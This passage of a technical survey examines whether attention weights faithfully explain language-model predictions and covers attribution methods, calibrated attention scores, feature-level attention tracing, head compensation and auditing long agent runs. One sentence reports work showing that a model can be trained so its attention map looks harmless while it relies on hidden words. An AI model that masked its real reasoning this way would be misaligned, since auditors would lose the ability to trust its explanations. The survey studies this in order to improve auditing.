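where $\alpha$ is the original row of weights. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for two identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for two sets that share no words. For a large number of texts, the search came close to this maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. A reader shown only the second map would give a quite different account of the same decision.

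Diabetes was the main exception. When the model found diabetes in a note, shuffling changed the prediction a lot and the search found no very different map. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are nearly conclusive, so the model depends on them. In notes without the diagnosis, the weights were as easy to change as elsewhere.

They concluded from the search only that an attention map can't establish that the model made its prediction because it attended to certain words, since other maps give the same prediction. They also acknowledged that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the maps they had found.

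### Training a model with a different map

Wiegreffe and Pinter based their reply on that last point. A model computes its attention weights from the text, using a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this component and set the weights directly, separately for each text. As the previous section showed, many different weights can produce the same output, and an average IMDb review has 179 weights that feed into a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter were therefore not surprised that the search succeeded. They also argued that a map may be a valid explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

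They first checked how much maps vary without interference by training the same model eight times from different random starting points. On SST, the maps stayed similar. On Diabetes, the maps for notes without the diagnosis differed greatly between training runs, so the strange maps that the search had found for those notes look less remarkable.

Next they trained whole models to have different maps. Each new model $a$ learned to imitate the predictions of an original model $b$ while moving its attention away from the original's, by minimising

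$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the two predictions, and the second measures the difference between the two maps. $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. A model trained this way has to produce its maps from the text by a rule that works across the whole dataset, so it has much less freedom than a search on one text.

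Such models existed for all four remaining datasets. On IMDb, one scored 0.905 against the original's 0.902, although its maps differed from the original's by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum. On Diabetes, a model whose maps differed by 0.409 still scored 0.775, the same as the original, but the score fell to 0.690 when the difference was 0.646. How much the maps can change without lowering the score therefore depends on the task.

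In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word on its own and then averages the results with whatever weights it receives. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this model too. Its F1 scores were as follows.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
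| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than the ones the simpler model learned. On SST and IMDb, the weights from the model trained to differ did worse than no weighting at all. On Anemia, they did as well as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset, which has mostly positive cases and a few telltale words, and where the trained model's maps stayed closer to the original ones. The IMDb result is stronger evidence than the Diabetes result, because the IMDb model trained to differ still predicted as well as the original, while the Diabetes model that supplied the 0.503 weights had itself dropped to 0.690.

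Jain and Wallace's main warning still applies to auditors after this reply. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention agrees poorly with other methods, and they trained models that made much the same predictions with very different attention maps. They write that this should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention. Their argument that an explanation need not be the only one works best for plausible explanations, and they grant that the stricter standard makes sense when someone wants to know which words were responsible for a prediction.

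They did establish that the original search exaggerated how arbitrary the weights are. Learned weights contain real information about which words are useful for a task, but a map of them can still be wrong about why the model made a particular prediction. A map of a hospital note might highlight "insulin" because that word is usually informative, even if the model would have given the note the same label without it. To find out, an auditor would have to remove the word and run the model again.

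Grimsley and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Bastings and Filippova, argue more generally that a causal explanation requires changing attention while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible in a neural network. Jain and Wallace held the word vectors fixed in their experiments, but they could not also keep the rule by which the model computes attention weights from those vectors. A model with altered weights is therefore not quite the same model they set out to explain.

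### Changing attention in generative models

Seven years later, Dangal and Shakya ran a related test on transformers that generate text. They examined function words, in which they included articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, because earlier work had suggested that these help a model carry information forward. If attention to function words is what helps, more of it should improve the model's use of earlier text. They added a bonus to the score of every function word before the softmax:

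$$a'_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}+B_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im}+B_m)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the usual score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, and $B_j$ is the bonus, which is zero for all other words. The bonus was the same in every head and layer. At the largest bonus tested, attention to function words rose by 16 per cent in one model and 24 per cent in another.

The change mostly did not help. GPT-2 and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters did not improve significantly. Meta's older OPT-1.3B model improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters got worse by up to 5 points.

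By contrast, inserting new commas at clause boundaries reduced the loss in prediction at distances of about 40 to 80 tokens, at least in GPT-2 and OPT. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what the model has stored in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive. This would fit the earlier examples in which a small weight on a long value vector made a large contribution. But they inserted their comparison words at random places, so the commas' position may explain part of the benefit.

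The experiment has other weaknesses. All the models are small, with fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and none had been further trained to act as an assistant. The two Llama results used only two random seeds each. Dangal and Shakya confirmed that attention had moved at a distance of only five tokens, but many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90, where an attention sink might have absorbed the bonus. A uniform bonus could also help some heads and harm others. The objection to the 2019 search applies here too, because these models never learned to work with the altered weights.

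Dangal and Shakya also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. Their main comparison does not support this. By a distance of 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 90 per cent in the smaller Llama model and by 82 per cent in OPT. At that distance, Llama picked the right name from four candidates 58.5 per cent of the time and OPT 84.0 per cent. This is what we would expect if attention drives retrieval, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't settle the question.

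The bonus experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that a type of word has more influence when it receives more attention on average. The experiment does not test whether an attention map explains a particular prediction, because it changes a whole class of words in all heads at once.

### Using gradients instead

Bastings and Filippova see no reason for developers to prefer attention, and they think much of this dispute is irrelevant. Researchers had even been judging attention by its agreement with gradients, when they could simply have used the gradients. Bastings and Filippova recommend gradients or other attribution methods, often called saliency methods.

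A plain gradient measures only sensitivity. Multiplying it by the word's vector gives an estimate of what the word contributed:

$$\nabla_{x_i}f_c(x)\cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $f_c(x)$ is the model's score for class $c$. If the score were $3x_1+x_2$, with $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=2$, the model would be more sensitive to the first input, but the contributions would be 0.3 and 2.

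Gradients can also miss an input whose effect has levelled off. Suppose an output equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without the input. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the change in the input. From $x=0$ to $x=2$, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the input's contribution is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

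Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some of these methods give unreliable results, and that a list of scores for separate words can't express how the words combine. They also accept that attention may suit other users and aims. For instance, attention trained to match human judgements has helped people finish a task faster. Bibal and colleagues add that models learn attention weights anyway, so developers wouldn't need a separate tool if those weights could be made explanatory.

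Newer tests suggest that auditors should not trust gradients by default either. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested both kinds of explanation on seven generative models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, took out the rest and measured how much of the prediction survived:

$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input})-s(\text{empty input})}$$

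where $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. In their illustration, a model rates a short review as positive with a score of 0.78, or 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 when the input is empty. The two words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79 per cent, of the signal. That number means little until someone knows how well other words would have done, so Basu and Chakraborty also tried 50 random sets of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats.

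The deletion test covered 56 combinations of model, English dataset and attribution method. In 18 of them, the explanation did worse than random tokens. Most of these were gradient explanations, which tended to highlight function words at the start of a sentence. On SST-2, a two-class version of SST, attention beat gradients in all seven models, but its own win rates were modest, ranging from 45 to 68 per cent, where 50 would be chance.

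The result could also depend on whether tokens were deleted or replaced. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention in one Llama model had a win rate of 86.4 per cent when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but 42.6 per cent when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. In a Qwen model, both versions gave about 77 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both versions and treating any difference between them as a measure of uncertainty, which an auditor can do for both attention and gradients.

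### What people learn from the maps

Another test is whether attention maps help the people who read them. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, assigned 180 participants with no background in the field to nine groups. All studied the predictions of a model that identifies birds in photographs. Eight of the groups also saw explanations, with a different method for each group, and the ninth saw none. The participants then predicted when the model would be right or wrong.

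The five groups that saw heatmaps over the photographs did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. Participants did better with two other methods. One named influential concepts, such as stripes, and the other described how the image would have to change for the model to give another answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, average usefulness ratings ranged from 1.5 to 2.1 for the heatmaps and from 6.1 to 7.4 for the three methods without heatmaps.

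Despite its title, the study tested heatmaps from attribution methods, some of them based on gradients, rather than attention weights of the kind discussed here. Its model was an older image network without a transformer's attention heads. If the result holds for text, it counts against the methods that Bastings and Filippova recommend as much as against attention. It may not hold, because people read a highlighted sentence differently from a photograph overlaid with a heatmap.

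In studies with text, people have often found attention maps convincing. Bibal and colleagues report one experiment in which judges agreed closely on whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to a prediction. Such judgements can show that a map is plausible but not that it is faithful. Basu and Chakraborty tested three models on about 400 examples each and found practically no correlation between how well an explanation matched the words people had marked as important and its win rate against random tokens. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues showed that developers can train a model so that its attention map looks harmless while the model relies on words the map hides.

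## Turning attention weights into usable evidence

Raw attention weights are unreliable as attributions, but an auditor can test which heads' weights predict the effect of removing a piece of text, and rely on those heads. When a weight seems to matter, the auditor can also investigate which features of the two tokens it connects made the head assign it.

### Calibrating attention against ablation

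*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that estimates which parts of a text, called sources, led a model to write a given passage. A source can be a token, a sentence or a paragraph, and it counts as influential if removing it makes the passage much less probable.

They started by observing that some attention heads are more informative than others. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The model correctly answered 21 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the kicker's three distances in the report, while two heads in other layers gave high weights to text that seemed unrelated. Averaging over all heads would mix the useful weights with the useless ones.

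AT2 first reduces each head's weights to one number per source:

$$A_h(s)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Y|}\sum_{i\in s}a^{h}_{ji}$$

Here $Y$ is the passage to explain, $|Y|$ is its length in tokens, and $a^{h}_{ji}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $i$ of source $s$ when the model writes token $j$. If the passage has two tokens, and a head gives a source sentence a total weight of 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, the head's average for that sentence is 0.5.

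The source's score is then a weighted sum over all the heads in the model:

$$\tau(s)=\sum_h \theta_h A_h(s)$$

AT2 learns the coefficients $\theta_h$ from ablations. For each training example, it removes each source with probability one half and measures how probable the original passage still is. It removes a source by stopping every head in every layer from attending to it. It then adds up the scores of the sources it kept. Training adjusts the coefficients to make these sums correlate as closely as possible with the measurements. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each, which takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times. AT2 can then score a new passage from its attention weights without any ablation.

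This made-up example has three sentences and two heads. After training, head 1 has a coefficient of 4 and head 2 has a coefficient of 0.

| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.8 |

The plain average ranks sentence B first, but AT2 ranks sentence A first. The AT2 scores have no unit because training depends only on correlation. They can be used to rank the sentences, but a score of 2.0 does not represent a share of the answer.

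### Measuring the quality of the scores

To find out which ranking is better, the auditor has to remove text again. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the passage when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are gone:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}=\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\text{ without the top }k)$$

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.82 with the full input $X$, 0.10 without A and 0.61 without B. The top-1 drop is log(0.82/0.10), or 2.1, for AT2 and log(0.82/0.61), or 0.3, for the plain average.

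The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores of all the sources. For each of several random ablations, it sums the scores of the remaining sources. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities.

| Sentences kept | Measured probability | Sum of AT2 scores | Sum of plain averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and C | 0.61 | 2.8 | 0.42 |
| A | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
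| B and C | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The AT2 sums rank the four cases in the same order as the measurements, so their LDS is 1. The plain averages have an LDS of −0.6.

Random ablation also helps with the earlier problem of a review that makes the same complaint twice. If each sentence has an even chance of being removed, each copy matters when the other is missing, so each gets about half the credit.

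### Results for documents and for a model's own thoughts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 400 examples from each of four datasets for news summaries and question answering. They also had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, write out its thoughts before answering, and treated parts of those thoughts as sources. This measures how much the answer depends on the text of a thought, but not whether the thought gives the model's real reasons.

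On both measures, AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as a separate linear model fitted to many ablations of each example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did quite poorly. Coefficients learned on a general dataset worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. However, the gradient method used only the size of the gradient, and one that also used the word's vector might have come closer to AT2.

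AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass (one run of the model over the text), even when the software had not saved the attention weights and AT2 had to recompute them. The separate linear models needed at least 32 forward passes per example to do as well. At that rate, AT2 needs about 2,000 examples to save the 64,000 passes used to train it. Someone who has to explain a single disputed answer would do better to ablate its input directly.

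An AT2 score is evidence about the sources, not the heads. Each ablation hides a source from all heads at once, so a high coefficient means only that a head's weights predict the effect of removing sources. Another head with a similar pattern may have carried the information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish whether a source influenced a claim from whether it supports the claim. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, that sentence should score highly even though it contradicts the claim.

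### Images in reasoning models

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the idea to models that reason at length about an image. Their method, vStream, divides the image into regions that roughly match objects or blocks of text. It learns one coefficient per head and estimates how much each region contributed to each reasoning step while the model is still writing. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. These are the averages over five types of task for one of their four models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

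| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through the layers | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM, which uses the model's internal activations | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

vStream matched the best slower methods at about one hundredth of their cost. Random scores might be expected to have an LDS of zero, but they reached 0.31. This is probably because even random positive scores add up to more when more regions remain, and the model is usually more confident when it can access more of the image. An LDS of 0.40 for averaged attention is therefore only a little better than chance.

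Calibration carried over less well than it had for AT2. When Kang and colleagues trained on one type of task and tested on another, the LDS fell from 0.70–0.74 to 0.53–0.65. Training on a mixture of all five types restored it.

They also learned the coefficients only from examples the model answered correctly. When the reasoning led to a wrong answer, the estimated effects matched the measured ones less well after about a fifth of the steps. The scores are therefore least reliable when an auditor is investigating a failure, so the auditor should check the important ones by ablation.

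### Breaking an attention score into features

Calibrated scores do not explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. In a multiple-choice question, the model has to attend to one of the options, and how it selects that option is the interesting part of the computation. *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes explaining this selection as the core remaining problem in understanding attention.

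Anthropic researchers had previously drawn attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside a model affect one another as it produces an output. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that tends to match a recognisable concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Researchers find features by training a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the vectors from a small number of active features.

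The early graphs took the attention weights as given, so some of the graphs were nearly useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traced this output to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model had attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with query-key attributions. If the vectors of the two tokens are sums of features, the score that enters the softmax is a sum over pairs of features:

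$$\text{score}=\sum_m\sum_n x_m\,y_n\,(u_m^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_n)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Here feature $m$ on the query side has strength $x_m$ and direction $u_m$, feature $n$ on the key side has strength $y_n$ and direction $v_n$, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The researcher sorts the feature pairs by size and reads their labels.

When the aunt's name was Mary Sue and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", two pairs of features each made an important contribution to the attention on "Sue". One pair matched "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'", and the other matched the aunt-or-uncle feature with itself. If the contributions were 3 and 2, for example, the score for "Sue" would be their sum, 5.

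A large score still doesn't show that the head affected the output. Kamath and colleagues therefore also compute head loadings, which divide the influence of one feature on another among the heads that carried it. For source feature $s$ and target feature $t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$x_s\,x_t\,(v_t^{\top}O_hV_h\,v_s)\;a^{h}_{ts}$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices and $a^{h}_{ts}$ is its attention weight between the two positions. The part in brackets measures how far the copied information points towards the target. Unlike the norm-based analysis described earlier, a head loading therefore takes direction into account. A long vector that points elsewhere gets a loading near zero.

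### Testing the explanation by changing features

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads with high loadings combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" only when calculating these heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They did not change the prompt or the value vectors, so the new prediction must have come from a change in where these heads attended.

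They used the same approach on a question about the year World War II ended, where 1945 was option B. The important heads attended to tokens that carried a "correct answer" feature, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. To test this explanation, the researchers weakened the feature on option B and added it to option A or C, and they report that the results confirmed it.

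Averaging over heads can also hide which heads are attending. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, some heads attend from the colour to "banana", but one group does so when the colour fits the object and another when it doesn't. An average map could therefore look much the same for both answers. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the attention calculation changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

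Kamath and colleagues acknowledge gaps in these explanations. Query-key attributions explain a token's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A score of 5 for "Sue" gives a weight of 0.95 if the only other token scores 2, but 0.12 if it scores 7. Someone still has to look through the other tokens by hand to find out what suppressed them. Sparse autoencoders also rebuild the vectors imperfectly, leaving error terms that nobody can interpret. In the multiple-choice case, such errors hid part of how the model came to mark 1945 as correct.

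The method is also laborious, and Kamath and colleagues call it "somewhat brute force". It requires a trained sparse autoencoder for every layer, and someone then has to read the feature pairs for each prompt by hand.

### Tracing what caused the attention

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, trace what causes a head to attend to a given token, without using trained features. A token's vector is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so they look for the smallest set of those components, and the smallest set of directions, without which the head would not have attended to that token. They get the candidate directions by applying singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into independent parts, to the head's combined query-key matrix.

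Franco and Crovella accounted for competition between tokens by subtracting the average score of the other tokens from the score of the chosen one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) replaces this approximation with the softmax itself. Its method, ACC++, pairs every earlier component with every direction and ranks the pairs by integrated gradients. It removes the highest-ranked pairs until the attention weight falls below a threshold, then runs the same search on the heads it has found.

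On prompts like the earlier one about Alice and Bob, the change cut the average trace in Google's Gemma-2 2B from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections. ACC++ needs one forward pass per prompt and no extra networks or altered prompts, so it is much easier to apply to many predictions than Anthropic's method, although a trace with 215 connections is still a lot to read.

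The traces also showed that a head can perform the same function using different signals, as one of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small did depending on the order of the names. When the correct name came second in the opening pair, the head used a signal from earlier heads, labelled "second item in a parallel pair", but when it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

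A language model wrote these labels, and another test checked whether they fitted the signals better than random text. In GPT-2 small 63 per cent of the labels passed, compared with 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. Franco and colleagues say they set the threshold by a rule of thumb and that ACC++ does not trace what made a feed-forward network produce a signal. The search also stops when a head's attention has changed, which doesn't guarantee that the answer would change. In separate experiments, though, removing some of the signals often affected performance on the task.

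### Testing for a suspected feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a guess about what a head is matching. Suppose a prompt lists a hat in box O and jam in box Z, then asks which box the jam is in. A head could find the box through the word "jam" or through the jam's position in the list. To isolate position, Lee and colleagues compare keys that match the query in position with keys that do not:

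$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[qk^{\top}\mid\text{match}]-\mathbb{E}[qk^{\top}\mid\text{no match}]$$

Here $q$ is a query, $k$ is a key, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many prompts. Other influences cancel out if they are the same in both groups. The singular value decomposition of the difference then gives the directions that carry the suspected feature.

Lee and colleagues built these averages from 3,000 prompts and tested them on 1,000 more. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, list position usually took up two or three dimensions and the item's name nine or ten. They swapped these parts of the keys between the right box and a wrong one. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect.

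In a similar test on categories, such as fruits and animals, the swap moved only part of the attention, so the heads must also have used features missing from the guess. The method can divide each score into named parts and an unexplained remainder, which an auditor can report. But the auditor has to know which feature to look for and be able to write prompts that isolate it, so the method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for finding out what happened.

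### Heads that compensate for one another

When an investigator disables part of a model, other parts may compensate and hide its importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, where disabling one attention layer caused another to have a larger effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures compensation as the difference between a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score and the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the compensation is about 0.3.

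In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many alterations to produce the same effect. They suspect that without this freezing, heads in later layers start attending to the token when earlier ones stop. Nam (2025) likewise found in *Causal Head Gating* that a model can contain several small groups of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on the others. An auditor who disables heads one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

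Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components do not switch on when another fails. They already oppose it in the intact model, and removing it reduces their opposition. The contribution of such a component $r$ follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal from the component under test. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the signal is reversed. A negative $\gamma_r$ makes $r$ a counterweight.

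Suppose the tested component adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and a counterweight has $\text{own}_r=0.5$ and $\gamma_r=-1$. In the intact model, the counterweight contributes −0.5, so the total is 1.5. Without the component's signal, the counterweight contributes 0.5, so the total is 0.5. The drop of 1 correctly measures the effect of removal on the output, but it understates the 2 that the component wrote.

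Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads responded this way on the name-completion task, and all seven were counterweights. These tasks are narrow, and in the larger models the researchers looked only at directions linked to words for truth and falsity. Earlier researchers had concluded that compensation was noisy and unlikely to have a single cause, so the account from Ahmad and colleagues still needs testing on other behaviour.

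Compensation is less of a problem when the auditor hides a sentence from every head, because no head can then read it directly. The model may still get the same information from elsewhere in the input. To test particular heads, the auditor can alter them as a group, then repeat the test with the other heads' attention frozen.

### What attention can contribute

Attention weights are evidence of how a model routes information between tokens, so they can supply only part of an explanation. Head loadings can help show what a head copied, and interventions can help show whether the copied information affected the model's output.

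The weights showed that the model drew on option B when it answered the World War II question. The feature pairs explained this choice by a "correct answer" feature, and the experiments tested whether moving that feature would change the answer. The explanation of how the model selected an option it had already marked as correct is therefore well supported. It only partly explains the answer, because how the model recognised 1945 as the right year remains largely unknown.

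## What changes when a run of many steps has to be explained

Suppose a customer who has already flown the outbound leg of a return trip asks an airline's service agent to cancel the trip and refund the £540 fare. At step 6, the agent looks up the fare rule, which allows a full refund before the first flight but only £60 in airport tax after it. The agent misreads the rule and notes that the ticket is refundable. At step 14, the booking system returns an itinerary that lists the first flight as flown, but the agent doesn't connect this with the rule. It writes a plan at step 20, refunds £540 instead of £60 at step 38, and closes the case at step 40.

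The example is made up, but its length is ordinary. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs, which averaged 28 steps for software repair and 33 for work in a computer terminal. The longest had about 200 steps.

### Where the extra difficulty comes from

After step 6, the agent relies on its note. It copies the word "refundable" into the plan at step 20, and from there into the refund request. An attribution method applied to step 38 would probably give the note or the plan a high score, and that would be a faithful explanation of the step. But the auditor could not tell from a high score that the note was wrong.

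By step 38, the agent has also written much of its own input. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a very simple task to test how this affects a model. They gave it a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Then they replaced some of its earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. They scored only whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited wrong total did not count against it.

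Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. An agent that works from its own notes may therefore still show the effect.

Some causes lie outside the model, as with the file paths described earlier. If the fare lookup had returned last year's rule, the agent could have read it correctly and still refunded the wrong amount, and its attention weights would not show why. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in the failed runs published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who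 labelled the runs had blamed an agent for all 25 failures. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a plain text search, so this result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the runs.

An agent also chooses among actions that nobody listed in advance. At step 38, it could have offered a voucher, reread the rule or passed the case to a member of staff. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that an attribution for a step is informative only alongside the actions the agent could have taken instead. The customer's wish for money may explain why the agent gave a refund rather than a voucher, but the note from step 6 explains why it refunded £540 rather than £60.

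Finally, a step can look reasonable even though the run has already gone wrong. Rahman and colleagues' annotators judged each step by the evidence the agent had at the time, and they labelled the last step correct in 84.1 per cent of failed software and terminal runs. How often a failure stays hidden depends on the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) classed 45 per cent of 393 failed airline runs as false successes, but only 3 per cent of 442 failed runs in telecom support.

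Step 38 also shows how much such labels depend on the annotator's standard for a correct step. The refund follows from the agent's note, so one annotator might call the step correct. Another might object that the agent still had the fare rule in its context and should have checked it before issuing the refund.

### The arithmetic of length

At 1,000 tokens a step, the airline run has 40,000 tokens. With 1,024 heads, the number in the smallest Llama 3.1 model, it produces

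$$1{,}024\times\frac{40{,}000\times 40{,}001}{2}\approx 8\times 10^{11}$$

attention weights. That is about 1,600 times as many as for a 1,000-token text, because the number grows roughly with the square of the length. At two bytes each, they would fill about 1.6 terabytes. Longer runs are common too: Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that a run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

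An auditor can reduce the volume by scoring whole steps, in the way that AT2 scores whole sentences. Forty steps have 780 pairs of an earlier and a later step, which is a manageable table. But someone still has to interpret the scores, and each interpretation could be wrong. If each step's explanation is right with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, the probability that all the explanations are right over 20 steps is

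$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

Over all 40 steps, it is 0.13.

In practice, the errors are often not independent. A gradient method that favours function words at the start of a sentence is likely to do so at every step, and an auditor who wrongly trusts the note from step 6 will misjudge each later step that uses it. If the errors always occurred together, in 5 per cent of runs, all 20 explanations would be right in the other 95 per cent. The auditor would get a fully correct set more often than with independent errors, but in the remaining runs every explanation would be wrong. Those wrong explanations might well agree with one another, so agreement between steps is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

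The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. Suppose the auditor notices and corrects 60 per cent of wrong explanations because a later step doesn't fit them. The rate of lasting mistakes then falls from 5 to 2 per cent per step, and the chance of explaining all 20 steps correctly rises to $0.98^{20}$, or 0.67.

### How an agent's errors accumulate

The same formula is often applied to the agent's own steps. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, never corrects itself and makes independent errors, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

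$$H_s\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps when $p=0.99$ and after about 693 when $p=0.999$, so a small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks possible.

In their experiments, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Most of the models they tested without reasoning were nearly perfect on the first turn of the running-total task, but even the best had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a similar decline in long agent runs, with average accuracy per step falling from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

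Errors also tend to follow errors. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. For terminal work, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent.

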